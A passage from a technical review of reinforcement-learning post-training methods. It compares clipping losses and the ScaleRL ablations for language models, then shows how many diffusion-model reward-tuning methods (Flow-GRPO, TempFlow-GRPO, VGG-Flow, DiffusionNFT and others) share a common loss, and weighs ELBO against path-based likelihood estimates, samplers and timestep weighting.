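| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 | −1.5 | −1.5 |
| 6 | 0 | 5 | −6 | −5 |

GSPO and CISPO both reached a much higher ceiling than DAPO, and CISPO was slightly ahead late in training. Tuning may explain part of DAPO's disadvantage, because its ceiling rose and then fell as the researchers raised the upper clipping limit. CISPO performed about equally well with caps of 4, 5 and 8. GSPO's performance also changed little once its clipping range was the right order of magnitude, but several of its runs broke down partway through. Restarting from an earlier checkpoint rescued the 8-billion-parameter runs but not the Scout runs.

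Three ways of normalising advantages gave similar curves: dividing by the standard deviation of the prompt's group, dividing by that of the whole batch, and not dividing at all. The first weights prompts differently from the other two, as Davis and Recht's formula shows, so on this evidence that difference in objective had little practical effect.

### What happened when each choice was left out

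Khatri and colleagues then started from the full ScaleRL recipe, reverted one choice at a time to its baseline, and trained each variant for 16,000 GPU-hours. They fitted the curves to the first 8,000 hours, and the second half of each run followed the prediction closely.

All the ceilings were within the margin of 0.02, including those for the run with DAPO's loss and the run without the 32-bit layer, two choices that had seemed to lower the ceiling earlier. The runs differed mainly in speed. With a common ceiling, B was 2.01 for ScaleRL and 1.77 for the version with DAPO's loss. If both had a midpoint of 2,542 hours, they would have made 91% and 88% of their gains, respectively, by 8,000 hours.

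The two sets of results are consistent if the 32-bit layer and CISPO partly solve the same problem. Numerical errors push some ratios past DAPO's limits, and DAPO then drops those tokens. More accurate ratios or a loss that keeps the tokens would each help, but using both would add little over using one. The early tests measured each fix without the other, while the later runs removed one and kept the other. Removing both from ScaleRL would test this explanation, but the leave-one-out design removes only one component at a time.

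The early ceilings are also less certain. The baseline became unstable after about 3,500 hours, so its ceiling of 0.52 is an extrapolation of the fitted curve to a level the run could not have held. The margin of 0.02 comes from three runs of the stable ScaleRL recipe, so it probably understates the uncertainty for the baseline.

Khatri and colleagues still recommend the 32-bit layer. It made little difference to the 8-billion-parameter model under ScaleRL, but it helped Scout, as expected if numerical mismatch affects mixture-of-experts models more.

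The same runs also provide evidence about stale samples. The older method generates a large batch and then makes eight updates on it. PipelineRL, which ScaleRL uses, sends new weights to the inference engine after every update, even in the middle of an answer. Khatri and colleagues describe its benefit inconsistently, as greater speed in the main text and as a higher performance ceiling in an appendix. The leave-one-out runs support the claim about speed.

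### Measures for unstable runs

*Nemotron-Cascade* offers another case in which a detail matters only when something else is wrong. Wang and colleagues trained models with GRPO against a reward model and found that runs with a small reward model collapsed early. They list three remedies: a KL penalty, averaging the loss within each answer instead of over all tokens, and reward shaping, which standardises the rewards in each group and squeezes them into the range from −1 to 1. The steps below are those of the best checkpoint before any collapse:

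| Reward model | Measures | Step | Arena-Hard | Arena-Hard, style-controlled | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | KL penalty | 350 | 46.6 | 43.1 | 52.6 |
| 7 billion | + averaging within answers | 550 | 48.7 | 46.6 | 53.2 |
| 7 billion | + reward shaping | 950 | 50.8 | 45.8 | 51.2 |
| 72 billion | All three | 500 | 90.0 | 89.1 | 73.8 |
| 72 billion | None | 600 | 91.0 | 89.4 | 75.0 |

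Wang and colleagues credit all three measures with extending stable training from 350 to 950 steps, but the first row already includes the KL penalty, so the extension comes from the other two. Reward shaping added 400 steps and two points on Arena-Hard, but the style-controlled and mathematics scores fell slightly.

With the 72-billion-parameter reward model, training was stable without any of the measures and did slightly better than with them. The starting model differs between the two halves of the table, so only rows with the same reward model are comparable. Even so, a paper that introduced reward shaping as a new algorithm could report a clear gain or a small loss, depending on its reward model.

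### Can a short run reveal the ceiling?

Newer studies agree that rankings change with compute. *IsoCompute Playbook* (Cheng, Xie and colleagues, 2026) used about 120,000 GPU-hours to vary the number of answers sampled per prompt. Runs with few answers improved faster at first but levelled off early, and runs with many answers overtook them at high compute. Khatri and colleagues found almost no effect from the same choice, but they kept the total batch size fixed and tried only 8 to 32 answers. In this comparison, Cheng and colleagues instead kept the number of prompts fixed and tried up to 2,048 answers.

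Separating the ceiling from speed is more controversial. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) argues that nobody can reliably identify the ceiling from runs that have not levelled off, and instead fits a straight line against the logarithm of compute. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) fitted both kinds of curve to a 14-billion-parameter model, and both matched the observed range well. If a line with no ceiling fits as well as a curve with one, the data provide little evidence of where the ceiling is.

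In the worked example, one curve has B = 1, a midpoint of 2,000 hours and a ceiling of 0.6. A second curve with the same start, B = 0.85, a midpoint of about 4,370 hours and a ceiling of 0.8 stays within 0.004 of the first from 500 to 2,000 hours, so it would be hard to distinguish them using measurements from that range. At 8,000 hours, the first curve is at 0.52 and the second is at 0.58.

The predicted ceiling also depends on the choice of formula. Khatri and colleagues' largest run used 100,000 GPU-hours and levelled off near 0.65. Their curve, fitted to the first half of the run, predicted this, while a power law fitted to the same data predicted a ceiling of 1.0. That is good evidence for the curve when a run has gone well past its midpoint, as the leave-one-out runs had by 8,000 hours. The early tests of losses and precision had less data past the midpoint, so their ceilings are more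 open to the objection.

A measured ceiling also depends on the test used. *A Primer in Post-Training Reasoning Data* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) warns that a higher score can come from a change in measurement as well as from a higher ceiling or faster learning. In Khatri and colleagues' small-batch runs, the pass rate on held-out problems from the training set kept rising after scores on outside benchmarks had stalled.

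## One loss behind reward tuning of diffusion models

PPO and GRPO also train image generators, most of which are diffusion models. These models turn random noise into an image over dozens of steps, and usually only the finished image gets a reward. Researchers have derived tuning methods for them from reinforcement learning, control theory and plain backpropagation, and the resulting formulas look unrelated. *Reward Score Matching* (Lee, Chang and colleagues, 2026) showed that more than a dozen of these methods minimise the same squared-error loss with different coefficients.

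### From noise to an image

A diffusion model learns by repairing damaged images. Training mixes a clean image x₀ with random noise ε. In flow models, a closely related type that includes Stable Diffusion 3.5, the mixture is usually

x_t = (1 − t) · x₀ + t · ε,

where the timestep t runs from 0 (the clean image) to 1 (pure noise). The signal-to-noise ratio, ((1 − t)/t)², is 81 at t = 0.1, 1 at t = 0.5 and about 0.01 at t = 0.9. To generate an image, the model starts from pure noise and works its way down to t = 0. The early, noisy steps largely settle the layout and subject, and the later, cleaner steps fill in the detail.

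The score of a noisy image is the gradient of its log probability density, ∇log p_t(x_t), which points towards more probable images. For one-pixel images whose values are normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, the score at x is −x. Networks may predict the noise, the clean image or, in flow models, the velocity ε − x₀, and known formulas convert each prediction into the score. The score also gives the model's best estimate of the clean image, which is the average of all the clean images that could have produced x_t.

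### The ideal correction to the score

The goal is the same as for language models, expected reward minus the KL penalty. Uehara, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Reinforcement Learning-Based Fine-Tuning of Diffusion Models*, review methods for pursuing it, with applications that range from attractive images to DNA and proteins. The optimum for finished images also has the same formula. At an intermediate timestep it becomes

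p_opt(x_t) = p_ref(x_t) · e^(V_t(x_t)/β) / Z.

V_t(x_t) is the reward that the best policy can expect if it continues from x_t, minus the KL penalty it has yet to pay. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and taking the gradient removes Z, which doesn't depend on x_t:

optimal score = reference score + ∇V_t / β.

In the one-pixel example, let the reward be the pixel's value and β be 1. The best policy then produces pixels centred on 1 instead of 0, and its score for clean images is −x + 1. The correction is 1, the slope of the reward. At t = 0.9, raising the noisy pixel by 1 raises the expected final pixel by only 0.12, and the correction is also 0.12.

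In *Diffusion Controller*, Yang, Ryu and colleagues (2026) use control theory to derive a similar split, in which the optimal score is the pretrained score plus a correction. They freeze the pretrained model and train a small side network to supply the correction.

### The squared-error loss

Nobody can compute ∇V_t exactly for real images, so every method relies on an estimate. If g is an estimate of ∇V_t / β, the common loss is the average, over timesteps and noisy images, of

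C₁ · [ ‖s_θ − (s_ref + γ · g)‖² + C₂ · ‖s_θ − s_old‖² ].

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| s_θ | Score of the policy |
| s_ref | Score of the reference model |
| s_old | Score of the policy that generated the current batch |
| γ | Weight on the reward gradient at this timestep |
| C₁ | Weight on the whole timestep |
| C₂ | Strength of the pull towards the policy that generated the batch |

If g is exact, γ = 1 and C₂ = 0, the optimal score minimizes the loss. If the network is also flexible enough to fit every timestep, C₁ then affects only how fast it learns. Changing γ changes the target. Setting γ to 2 at a timestep doubles the correction there, which is roughly equivalent to halving beta at that timestep.

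The plain policy gradient contains no squared error, but it fits the loss after a few lines of algebra. One denoising step computes

next image = κ · x_t + Ω · s_θ + σ · ε,

where κ, Ω and σ are numbers set by the sampler and ε is fresh noise. The step's log probability is −‖next image − mean‖² / (2σ²) plus a constant, so its gradient with respect to the score is (Ω/σ) · ε. The KL divergence between the policy's step and the reference model's is Ω²‖s_θ − s_ref‖² / (2σ²). The gradient of the loss, which is the KL penalty minus the reward, is therefore

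β(Ω²/σ²)(s_θ − s_ref) − r(Ω/σ)ε = β(Ω²/σ²) · [ s_θ − (s_ref + σrε/(βΩ)) ].

This is the gradient of the common loss with g = σrε/(βΩ), γ = 1, C₁ = βΩ²/(2σ²) and C₂ = 0.

DDPO and DPOK brought policy gradients to diffusion models in 2023, and Flow-GRPO brought GRPO to flow models in 2025. These methods add importance ratios and clipping, which give C₂ = r/β. Methods that use an advantage put it in place of r. When clipping stops a sample's update, its γg and C₂ both become zero. When the advantage is negative, C₂ is negative too, so the second term pushes the policy away from the old one. Only clipping and the KL penalty then limit the update.

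The match is a close approximation for these methods, because it replaces the importance ratio minus one with the ratio's logarithm. At a ratio of 1.0001, a typical clipping limit for these methods, these two quantities differ by about five billionths.

The remaining methods use the reward's gradient, so they need a differentiable reward model. ReFL stops denoising at a noisy image, predicts the clean image in one step and differentiates the reward of that prediction. VGG-Flow also uses a one-step prediction, and trains the velocity to match the reference velocity plus a reward gradient. DRaFT backpropagates the finished image's reward through the denoising steps. Adjoint Matching, which comes from control theory, solves an equation backwards along the whole denoising path to carry the reward gradient to earlier steps.

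| Method | Source of the reward gradient | Weighting added across timesteps | Limit on each update, besides the KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDPO, DPOK, Flow-GRPO | Rewards of finished images | None | Clipping, C₂ |
| TempFlow-GRPO | Rewards of several finished images per step | γ = 9σ/4 | Clipping, C₂ |
| GRPO-Guard | Rewards of finished images | γ = σΩ/(step size) | Clipping |
| ReFL | Backpropagation from the best guess | Rises with noise | None |
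| VGG-Flow | Backpropagation from the best guess | Falls with noise, as (1 − t)² | None |
| DRaFT-K | Backpropagation from the finished image | Zero before the last K steps | None |
| Adjoint Matching | Gradient carried back along the whole path | None | None |

VGG-Flow and another method, Residual ∇-DB, fit the loss only after some parts are removed. Both train an extra network to correct errors in g. Lee and colleagues measured that network's output and found it negligible next to the reward gradient. Removing the network saved time and mostly preserved the trade-off between reward and distance from the reference model. In one comparison, the full VGG-Flow did slightly better on that trade-off but needed about twice the memory.

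Averaging in the code also affects the coefficients. SQDF, another backpropagation method, averages its KL term over the d numbers that make up an image, but does not average the reward this way. According to Lee and colleagues, its reported KL coefficient α therefore corresponds to a beta of 2α/d. Stable Diffusion 1.5 normally uses 16,384 numbers per image, so reading α as beta would overstate beta by a factor of more than 8,000.

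### Biased gradients and noisy gradients

Backpropagating from a best guess takes little compute but is inaccurate at noisy steps, because the best guess is an average of the possible final images. If a noisy image could become either a cat facing left or a cat facing right, the average is a blur that the model would never produce. The reward of the blur can differ greatly from the average reward of the two cats.

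In a one-pixel example, suppose clean pixels are −1 or 1 with equal probability and the reward is the square of the value. Every clean pixel has a reward of 1, so the correct gradient is zero everywhere. But at t = 0.5, if the noisy pixel is 0.25, the best guess of the clean value is 0.46, which has a reward of only 0.21. Raising the noisy pixel by 0.01 raises the guess's reward by about 0.015, so backpropagation gives a nonzero gradient. At t = 0.1, the clean value is almost certain given a typical noisy pixel, so the error is close to zero.

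Full backpropagation through every denoising step avoids this bias but needs too much memory, so in practice DRaFT-K covers only the last few steps.

Methods such as Flow-GRPO need only the reward's value, so the reward can also be a program that counts objects. They multiply the reward r by the noise ε that the sampler added at a step. Images whose noise pointed in a helpful direction get higher rewards, and the average of r · ε gives the gradient. Estimates from single samples vary widely. If the reward is 2 + 3ε, the true slope is 3, but noise of −1, 0.5 and 2 gives estimates of 1, 1.75 and 16. Averaging over more images and subtracting the mean reward both reduce the error.

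These estimates become less precise as the image is denoised. Lee and colleagues put the variance of g at about (σ/(βΩ))², divided by the number of images sampled from that point. With Flow-GRPO's sampler and equal step sizes, the variance is proportional to (1 − t)/t, so it is 81 times as large at t = 0.1 as at t = 0.9.

Measurements suggest that the true gradient does not grow enough to offset the higher variance. *TempFlow-GRPO* (He, Fu and colleagues, 2025) generated 24 images for each of 200 prompts, with random noise at only one step. The noise changed the reward a lot in the first few steps but hardly at all in the last few. At clean steps, the policy gradient therefore depends on a tiny effect on a reward that varies mostly for other reasons.

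### Weights that compensate for the estimator

Many methods reduce the weight of the timesteps where their estimates are worst. VGG-Flow reduces the weight of noisy steps by multiplying the reward gradient by (1 − t)², which is 0.81 at t = 0.1 and 0.01 at t = 0.9. TempFlow-GRPO and GRPO-Guard, which use sampled rewards, reduce the weight of clean steps instead. ReFL is an exception unless its choice of timesteps compensates, because its formula gives more weight to noisy steps, where its gradient is most biased.

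The original papers often justify their schedules differently. Lee and colleagues report that SQDF gives noisy steps little weight on the grounds that they barely influence the final image. They object that these steps often determine what the image shows, and argue that the schedule makes more sense as protection against approximation errors.

TempFlow-GRPO differs only slightly from plain GRPO. Apart from sampling several images per step, its update equals plain GRPO's multiplied by 9σ/4, where σ is the noise that the sampler adds at that step. The multiplier is 0.225 when σ is 0.1 and 1.8 when σ is 0.8, so the noisier step's weight relative to the cleaner one is eight times what it is in plain GRPO. He and colleagues normalise these weights to average 1, so a factor of 9/4 corresponds to an average σ of 4/9.

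TempFlow-GRPO presents its weighting as a way to correct an imbalance between steps. In its derivation, plain GRPO multiplies the gradient by √((1 − t)/t) when step sizes are equal, so a step at t = 0.1 counts nine times as much as one at t = 0.9. The new weighting makes all steps count equally. By Lee and colleagues' measure, plain GRPO already gives steps of equal size equal weight, and TempFlow-GRPO gives more weight to the noisy ones.

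Both descriptions apply to the same updates. He and colleagues assume that the advantage is equally informative about every step. That is reasonable when only one step is random and the rewards are normalised separately for each step, as TempFlow-GRPO's sampling allows. Plain GRPO uses one advantage for every step, and clean steps contribute more random error but no extra signal, so the weighting there mainly suppresses noise.

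Timestep weighting is older than reward tuning. *ReCAST* (2026) lists several schemes from ordinary diffusion training, including one called Min-SNR that bases the weights on the signal-to-noise ratio. Weighting can also enter unnoticed through the choice of what the network predicts. Ma, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Timestep Weighting*, show that errors in the velocity, the clean image and the noise are the same error with different weights, as long as one network output supplies all three predictions:

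| Error in the loss | Weight relative to velocity | t = 0.1 | t = 0.5 | t = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Velocity | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Clean image | t² | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.81 |
| Noise | (1 − t)² | 0.81 | 0.25 | 0.01 |

Ma and colleagues studied methods that use a prediction error in place of an exact log probability. Three published methods, FPO, FPO++ and V-GRPO, measure the error in predicting the noise, the velocity and the clean image respectively, so they weight timesteps differently even where nobody chose a schedule. The original FPO paper had reported unstable image training. In Ma and colleagues' experiments, switching from velocity weighting to clean-image weighting substantially reduced the deterioration for several rewards.

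The best weighting depended on the reward. Ma and colleagues tuned a small model on CIFAR-10, a set of images 32 pixels wide, with six rewards. Rewards for looking like a car generally worked best with a strong emphasis on noisy steps, while a reward for matching edges worked better with something closer to the clean-image weighting. On three rewards, a schedule that started with noisy steps and gradually shifted towards cleaner ones beat the best fixed weighting they tried. On two robot-control tasks learned from scratch, a schedule in the opposite direction worked better than the fixed weightings.

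### What the redesigns changed

Lee and colleagues used the common loss to find weak points in four existing methods. They began with a two-dimensional toy problem in which they could calculate the ideal correction. Estimates made by backpropagating from a best guess one step ahead were badly biased at noisy steps, while estimates from finished samples were unbiased but needed many more draws. With few samples, a slightly biased estimate could still be more accurate than an unbiased one. Because the toy reward was linear, the reward of an average equaled the average reward, so the bias must have come from something other than blurry guesses.

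They then redesigned TempFlow-GRPO on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, with a reward for attractive images. TempFlow-GRPO samples six images from every step, although clean steps give noisier estimates. The redesign sampled four to ten, with more at cleaner steps, and skipped the last step because clipping already removed most of its update. It also changed the clipping rule so that a given limit meant the same at every timestep. The reward rose faster, with a similar trade-off against KL divergence. Spreading the images almost evenly over the remaining steps also beat the original, but by less.

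For GenEval, Lee and colleagues instead concentrated the samples on the noisiest steps. GenEval checks whether an image contains the requested objects in the right number, colours and positions, and the noisy steps mostly determine these properties. The redesign sampled 6, 6, 8 and 10 images at the four noisiest steps and none at the others. It also used GRPO-Guard's weighting and the new clipping rule. It scored 0.97, matching TempFlow-GRPO's published result with about a fifth of the estimated training compute.

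The fivefold saving is uncertain because Lee and colleagues did not rerun the baseline. They read its progress off a figure in He and colleagues' paper and estimated its running time from the time per step. They also left out the time spent computing GenEval rewards. Without the baseline's checkpoints, they couldn't compare how far the two models had moved from the reference. The redesigned model was slightly better than the published baseline at counting (0.98 against 0.96) and worse at matching colours to objects (0.87 against 0.91). Its score on PickScore, a model of human preferences between images, fell from 22.67 before tuning to 22.28 after.

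PCPO is a policy-gradient method that follows a single continuation through all 50 denoising steps. On the older Stable Diffusion 1.5, a redesigned version that sampled four continuations at every tenth step and none at the rest raised the reward faster and gave a better trade-off between reward and KL divergence.

The other two redesigns were of VGG-Flow and Residual ∇-DB. Earlier tests of such methods had mostly rewarded beauty, which hid the bias at noisy steps. The original designs did much worse when prompts also required the right objects. Lee and colleagues replaced the reward gradient at the best guess with the gradient at the finished image, applied directly to the earlier step. This is still an approximation, because it ignores how the intervening denoising steps transform a change. They also restored weight to noisy steps. For VGG-Flow, they changed the weight from (1 − t)² to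 (1 − t)/2, which raised it from 0.01 to 0.05 at t = 0.9 and lowered it from 0.81 to 0.45 at t = 0.1. Both methods gained reward much faster.

### Estimator or weighting

Lee and colleagues call the estimator the primary difference between methods, and treat timestep weighting and update limits as secondary adjustments to the coefficients. Their best evidence comes from VGG-Flow, where they tested the old estimator with milder weighting, including the exact schedule from their redesign. The full redesign did substantially better, so weighting alone can't explain the gain. A similar test with Residual ∇-DB gave the same result.

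In He and colleagues' ablation, by contrast, weighting contributed about twice as much as a better estimator. After 1,200 training steps, their weighting raised Flow-GRPO's GenEval score from 0.82 to 0.92. Sampling several images from the same step, which improves the estimator, added about 0.05, and grouping images that started from the same noise added another 0.02.

Part of that gain came from faster training. Flow-GRPO reached 0.95 after 5,600 steps, and TempFlow-GRPO got there in about 2,000. TempFlow-GRPO ended at 0.97 after 3,800 steps, so the final difference was much smaller than the difference at 1,200 steps. The gain also depends on the baseline. With PickScore as the reward, TempFlow-GRPO finished about 1.7% above the original Flow-GRPO but only about 1.0% above a version with better reward normalisation.

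The ranking is best read as a description of how the formulas differ. It doesn't predict which change will matter most in a given run, and the GenEval redesign can't show this either because it changed sampling, weighting and clipping together. Weighting and the estimator also interact. Down-weighting a timestep helps most when the estimate there is poor, so a better estimator can make the same schedule unnecessary or even harmful.

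### Methods that do not fit

DiffusionNFT fits the common loss only approximately. It generates images with the old policy, adds noise to them again and trains the velocity towards

v_old + (c/b) · (v_image − v_old),

where v_image is the velocity that leads from the generated image to the added noise, c is the image's advantage limited to between −1 and 1, and b is a fixed coefficient. With b = 1 and c = 0.5, the target lies halfway between the old velocity and the image's own. A negative c puts the target on the far side of the old velocity, away from the image. The method therefore imitates good images and avoids bad ones, but it never adds an estimated reward gradient to the reference score. Lee and colleagues describe it as a practical approximation to the same goal, and suggest that the approximation may make it less stable.

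Even the methods that fit share an objective slightly different from the ideal one. Their estimates use the reward of the finished image and handle the KL penalty separately at each step, whereas V_t also subtracts the penalties from later steps. Suppose a noisy image leads equally often to rewards of 0 and 2 under the reference model, and β is 1. After optimal tuning, the expected reward is 1.76, but V_t is 1.43. Lee and colleagues give a corrected estimator that includes the later penalties, but they haven't tested when the difference matters.

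Diffusion-DPO, which adapts DPO to diffusion models, doesn't fit the common loss because it learns from a fixed set of preference pairs, while the common loss needs rewards for images that the model generates during training. Both approaches are built on the same KL-regularised goal, so they can have the same optimum even though their losses differ.

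## Likelihood estimates, samplers and guidance in diffusion training

Flow-GRPO and other policy-gradient methods multiply an advantage by ∇log π, so they need the log probability of the model's output, as do importance ratios and the KL penalty. For a language model, this is simply the sum of the log probabilities of the output's tokens. It is harder to calculate for a diffusion model because many denoising paths can lead to the same image, and the image's probability adds up all of them. An exact calculation exists for samplers without random noise, but it takes too much computation to repeat at every update. Researchers therefore use estimates, and the choice of estimate restricts which samplers they can use.

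### Two substitutes for the log probability

Path-based estimates use the probability of the whole denoising path instead of that of the final image. As derived earlier for the plain policy gradient, each noisy step has a log probability of −‖next image − mean‖² / (2σ²) plus a constant. The training program stores every intermediate image, recomputes each mean with the current network and adds up the log probabilities.

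Suppose a one-pixel step with σ = 0.1 landed 0.10 above the old mean, and an update raises the mean by 0.02. The log probability rises from −0.50 to −0.32, so the importance ratio is about 1.20. Flow-GRPO clips each step's ratio separately and adds them up, instead of multiplying them into one ratio for the path.

The evidence lower bound (ELBO) needs only the finished image x₀. As in ordinary diffusion training, the program mixes the image with fresh noise ε at a random timestep t and measures how well the network recovers the velocity:

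log π(x₀) ≈ −average of w(t) · ‖v(x_t, t) − (ε − x₀)‖², up to a constant.

The better the network recovers the velocity, the higher the estimated probability. With the weight w(t) = (1 − t)/t, the right-hand side is a lower bound on the log probability. According to *DiPOD* (2026), the bound is exact only for a perfectly trained model under ideal assumptions. In practice, the estimate often uses a single draw of t and ε. If an update lowers the weighted error from 0.50 to 0.45, the estimated importance ratio is e^0.05, or about 1.05.

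Xue, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Advantage Weighted Matching*, proved that the two estimates lead to closely related updates. Apart from errors due to finite step sizes, path-based training is ordinary denoising training with the next, still noisy image as the target instead of the clean one. Both targets are right on average, but the noisy one varies more. For a step from t = 0.5 to t = 0.4, the variance averages at most 4 with the clean target, and by their formula the noisy target adds 3.2. When they pretrained small image models with each target, the models learned more slowly with the noisy one.

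### Samplers and guidance

A sampler based on a stochastic differential equation (SDE) adds fresh noise at each denoising step. A sampler based on an ordinary differential equation (ODE) adds none, so the starting noise determines the image, and the sampler usually needs fewer steps. Path-based estimates require an SDE sampler because the formula for a step's probability is undefined when the noise level σ is zero. The ELBO works with images from any sampler and doesn't require keeping the intermediate images.

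Most image generators also use classifier-free guidance. The network runs twice per step, once with the prompt and once without it, and the sampler exaggerates the difference:

v = v_without + s · (v_with − v_without).

A typical scale s is 4.5. Guidance makes images match their prompts better but doubles the compute needed for sampling. The images also no longer come from the network's ordinary velocity, so an estimate based on that velocity describes a different distribution from the one that produced them. This is much like the mismatch between inference and training engines in language models.

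### Four losses in one comparison

Choi, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Design Space of Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models*, tried to separate the effects of the loss, the estimate and the sampler. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with four losses:

| Loss | How it works |
|---|---|
| EPG | Plain policy gradient with importance ratios and the group's mean reward as the baseline |
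| PEPG | Adds a penalty for moving away from the policy that generated the batch |
| PAR | Fits the log importance ratio to the advantage by squared error |
| GRPO | Clips the ratio and divides advantages by the group's standard deviation |

EPG, PEPG and PAR provably share the usual KL-regularised optimum. For PEPG and PAR, the exact solution in each round is a weighted geometric mean of the old policy and that optimum, so repeated rounds converge to the optimum.

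These results come from training on GenEval, a test of whether an image contains the requested objects. The training did not use PickScore, a model of human preferences.

| Loss | Estimate | Sampler in training | GenEval | PickScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EPG | Path | SDE | 0.92 | 21.39 |
| EPG | Path | SDE with guidance | 0.95 | 22.48 |
| EPG | ELBO | SDE | 0.90 | 22.00 |
| EPG | ELBO | ODE | 0.96 | 22.77 |
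| PEPG | ELBO | SDE | 0.96 | 23.25 |
| PEPG | ELBO | ODE | 0.96 | 22.85 |
| PAR | ELBO | SDE | 0.94 | 22.79 |
| PAR | ELBO | ODE | 0.96 | 22.97 |
| GRPO | ELBO | ODE | 0.94 | 22.45 |

With the ELBO and an ODE sampler, all four losses scored between 0.94 and 0.96. Over three repeats each, PEPG averaged 0.95 and PAR averaged 0.96, with standard deviations of at most 0.01. Choi and colleagues conclude that the likelihood estimate is the dominant factor and the loss matters much less.

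The GenEval scores alone don't support that ranking. The researchers tried path-based estimates only with EPG, and GRPO only with the ELBO and an ODE sampler. Only one pair of runs differs in the estimate but uses the same loss and sampler, both without guidance. In that pair, the path-based run scored 0.92 and the ELBO run scored 0.90. That ELBO run was also the only run in which the researchers had to cap the gradient's size to keep training stable.

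With the ELBO and an SDE sampler, the losses range from 0.90 to 0.96, a spread wider than the gap between the two estimates. Some of that spread may be because PEPG made two updates per round of samples and EPG made one.

### Better scores or faster training

The ELBO's advantage is much clearer in training time. PEPG with the ELBO and an ODE sampler reached the target GenEval score of 0.95 in 90 GPU-hours, averaged over three runs, while PAR took 102 and Flow-GRPO took 423. Choi and colleagues list 750 hours for EPG with path-based estimates, which reached only 0.93. They report that PEPG was 4.6 times as efficient as Flow-GRPO and twice as efficient as DiffusionNFT.

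Most of the speedup over Flow-GRPO came from changing the sampler. Training with the ELBO and an SDE sampler was only 1.24 times as fast as Flow-GRPO. Switching to an ODE sampler made training faster by a further factor of about 3.8, close to the fourfold speedup expected from taking 10 steps per image instead of 40.

The factor of 1.24 understates what the estimate itself contributes, though. Flow-GRPO took 10 guided steps per image, or about 20 network evaluations, half as many as the ELBO run's 40 unguided steps. The Flow-GRPO run lasted 4,100 rounds of 48 prompts, while the ELBO runs lasted 360. The ELBO therefore reduces the number of images needed and also permits a sampler that uses less compute per image.

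DiffusionNFT also trains on finished images from an ODE sampler, but it doesn't estimate probabilities. The comparison with it has a different weakness, because Choi and colleagues gave PEPG two updates per round and DiffusionNFT one, which could account for some of the twofold difference. *DiffusionNFT* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) had reported a GenEval score of 0.98 after about 1,000 iterations and speeds 3 to 25 times those of Flow-GRPO, depending on the task. The two efficiency figures from Choi and colleagues imply that DiffusionNFT's advantage over Flow-GRPO on GenEval is only about 2.3 times.

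Results for Advantage Weighted Matching (AWM) differ even more. AWM weights the ordinary denoising loss by the advantage, which amounts to a policy gradient with the ELBO. Xue and colleagues reported that it matched Flow-GRPO's score of 0.95 about 16.5 times faster and later reached 0.985. In the rerun by Choi and colleagues, it scored 0.89, below both of their path-based runs. *Distribution-Based Regularization for Reward Fine-Tuning Diffusion and Flow Models* (2026) lists 0.95 for AWM, 0.95 for Flow-GRPO and 0.96 for DiffusionNFT. The low score therefore probably reflects how the rerun was configured, and using the ELBO doesn't guarantee a good result.

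Improved path-based methods have also narrowed the gap in speed. *SGA-Flow-GRPO* (2026) reports a GenEval score of 0.95 after 1,800 steps for its own method and 0.94 after 1,700 for DiffusionNFT. The DiffusionNFT figures match those that Zheng and colleagues published for a model trained on five rewards, so the two runs may not both have used GenEval as the only reward. The same number of steps can also take different amounts of compute. *FlowAWR* (2026) measured 1.59 GPU-hours per round of sampling for its own method, which uses about as much compute as DiffusionNFT, and 3.14 for the path-based TempFlow-GRPO.

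In *FewStepRL*, Lin, Ren and colleagues (2026) studied models that generate an image in a few steps, so sampling takes little compute for every method. They implemented versions of Flow-GRPO, AWM and DiffusionNFT in one codebase. Methods that differentiate the reward worked best where that was possible and practical. Otherwise, DiffusionNFT-style methods generally reached high rewards in relatively few iterations, which suggests that efficient sampling isn't their only advantage.

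### An estimate that needs the right weights

The ELBO's timestep weighting mattered as much as the choice of the ELBO itself. Choi and colleagues tested three weightings with PEPG and an ODE sampler, using either one timestep per estimate or all of them. In both versions, training was stable with constant weights and with weights that adapt to the size of the error, but unstable with the path-KL weighting, (1 − t)/t, which heavily favours nearly clean images.

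Path-KL is the weighting that makes the formula a bound on the log probability. The version with the most direct theoretical justification therefore failed, while rough estimates from a single timestep did about as well as estimates from all timesteps. This makes it doubtful that the ELBO works because it estimates likelihood accurately. A simpler explanation is that finished images give a less noisy training target, as long as the weights don't concentrate on nearly clean images.

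Other experiments fit this explanation. Xue and colleagues found that w(t) = 1 or w(t) = t worked better than the theoretical weighting. In DiffusionNFT, which has no likelihood to estimate, the weighting 1 − t made training collapse. Some of the same researchers have since moved away from likelihoods too. In *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models via Velocity Matching* (2026), Choi, Guo and colleagues describe estimated likelihood ratios as biased and highly variable, and replace them with a reward-weighted velocity loss that includes DiffusionNFT as a special case.

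*Designing Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), from Peking University, is the best independent test. It derives Flow-GRPO, AWM and DiffusionNFT from one formula, in which the methods differ in how they estimate the reward gradient, weight timesteps and sample. On four prompts, with 128 denoising paths each, the path-based estimate had 13.8 times the variance of the estimate from finished images.

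They then trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on PickScore without guidance in three ways. The path-based version learned steadily. The finished-image version with its theoretical weights became unstable and failed, although its estimates were less noisy. With AWM's weights, the same estimate learned much faster than the path-based version. This confirms that finished images give a better signal, but it contradicts the idea that the choice of estimate matters most, because training with the better estimate still failed when the weights were wrong.

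A further experiment supports the same conclusion. Xu and colleagues built an estimate that averages over all the images in a group, which can cut the variance by another 67.5%. Adding it to a version of DiffusionNFT that lacked one of the usual stabilisers made training more stable but lowered the score. The method reached a PickScore of 23.52 in 60 GPU-hours only after they also changed the weights, while the original DiffusionNFT reached 23.38 in 160 GPU-hours.

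### Clipping and the choice of loss

Choi and colleagues also conclude that clipping is unimportant, because GRPO scored 0.94 with it and the other three losses scored 0.96 without it. GRPO also divides advantages by the standard deviation, so this comparison tests two changes at once. It also covers only the ELBO with an ODE sampler.

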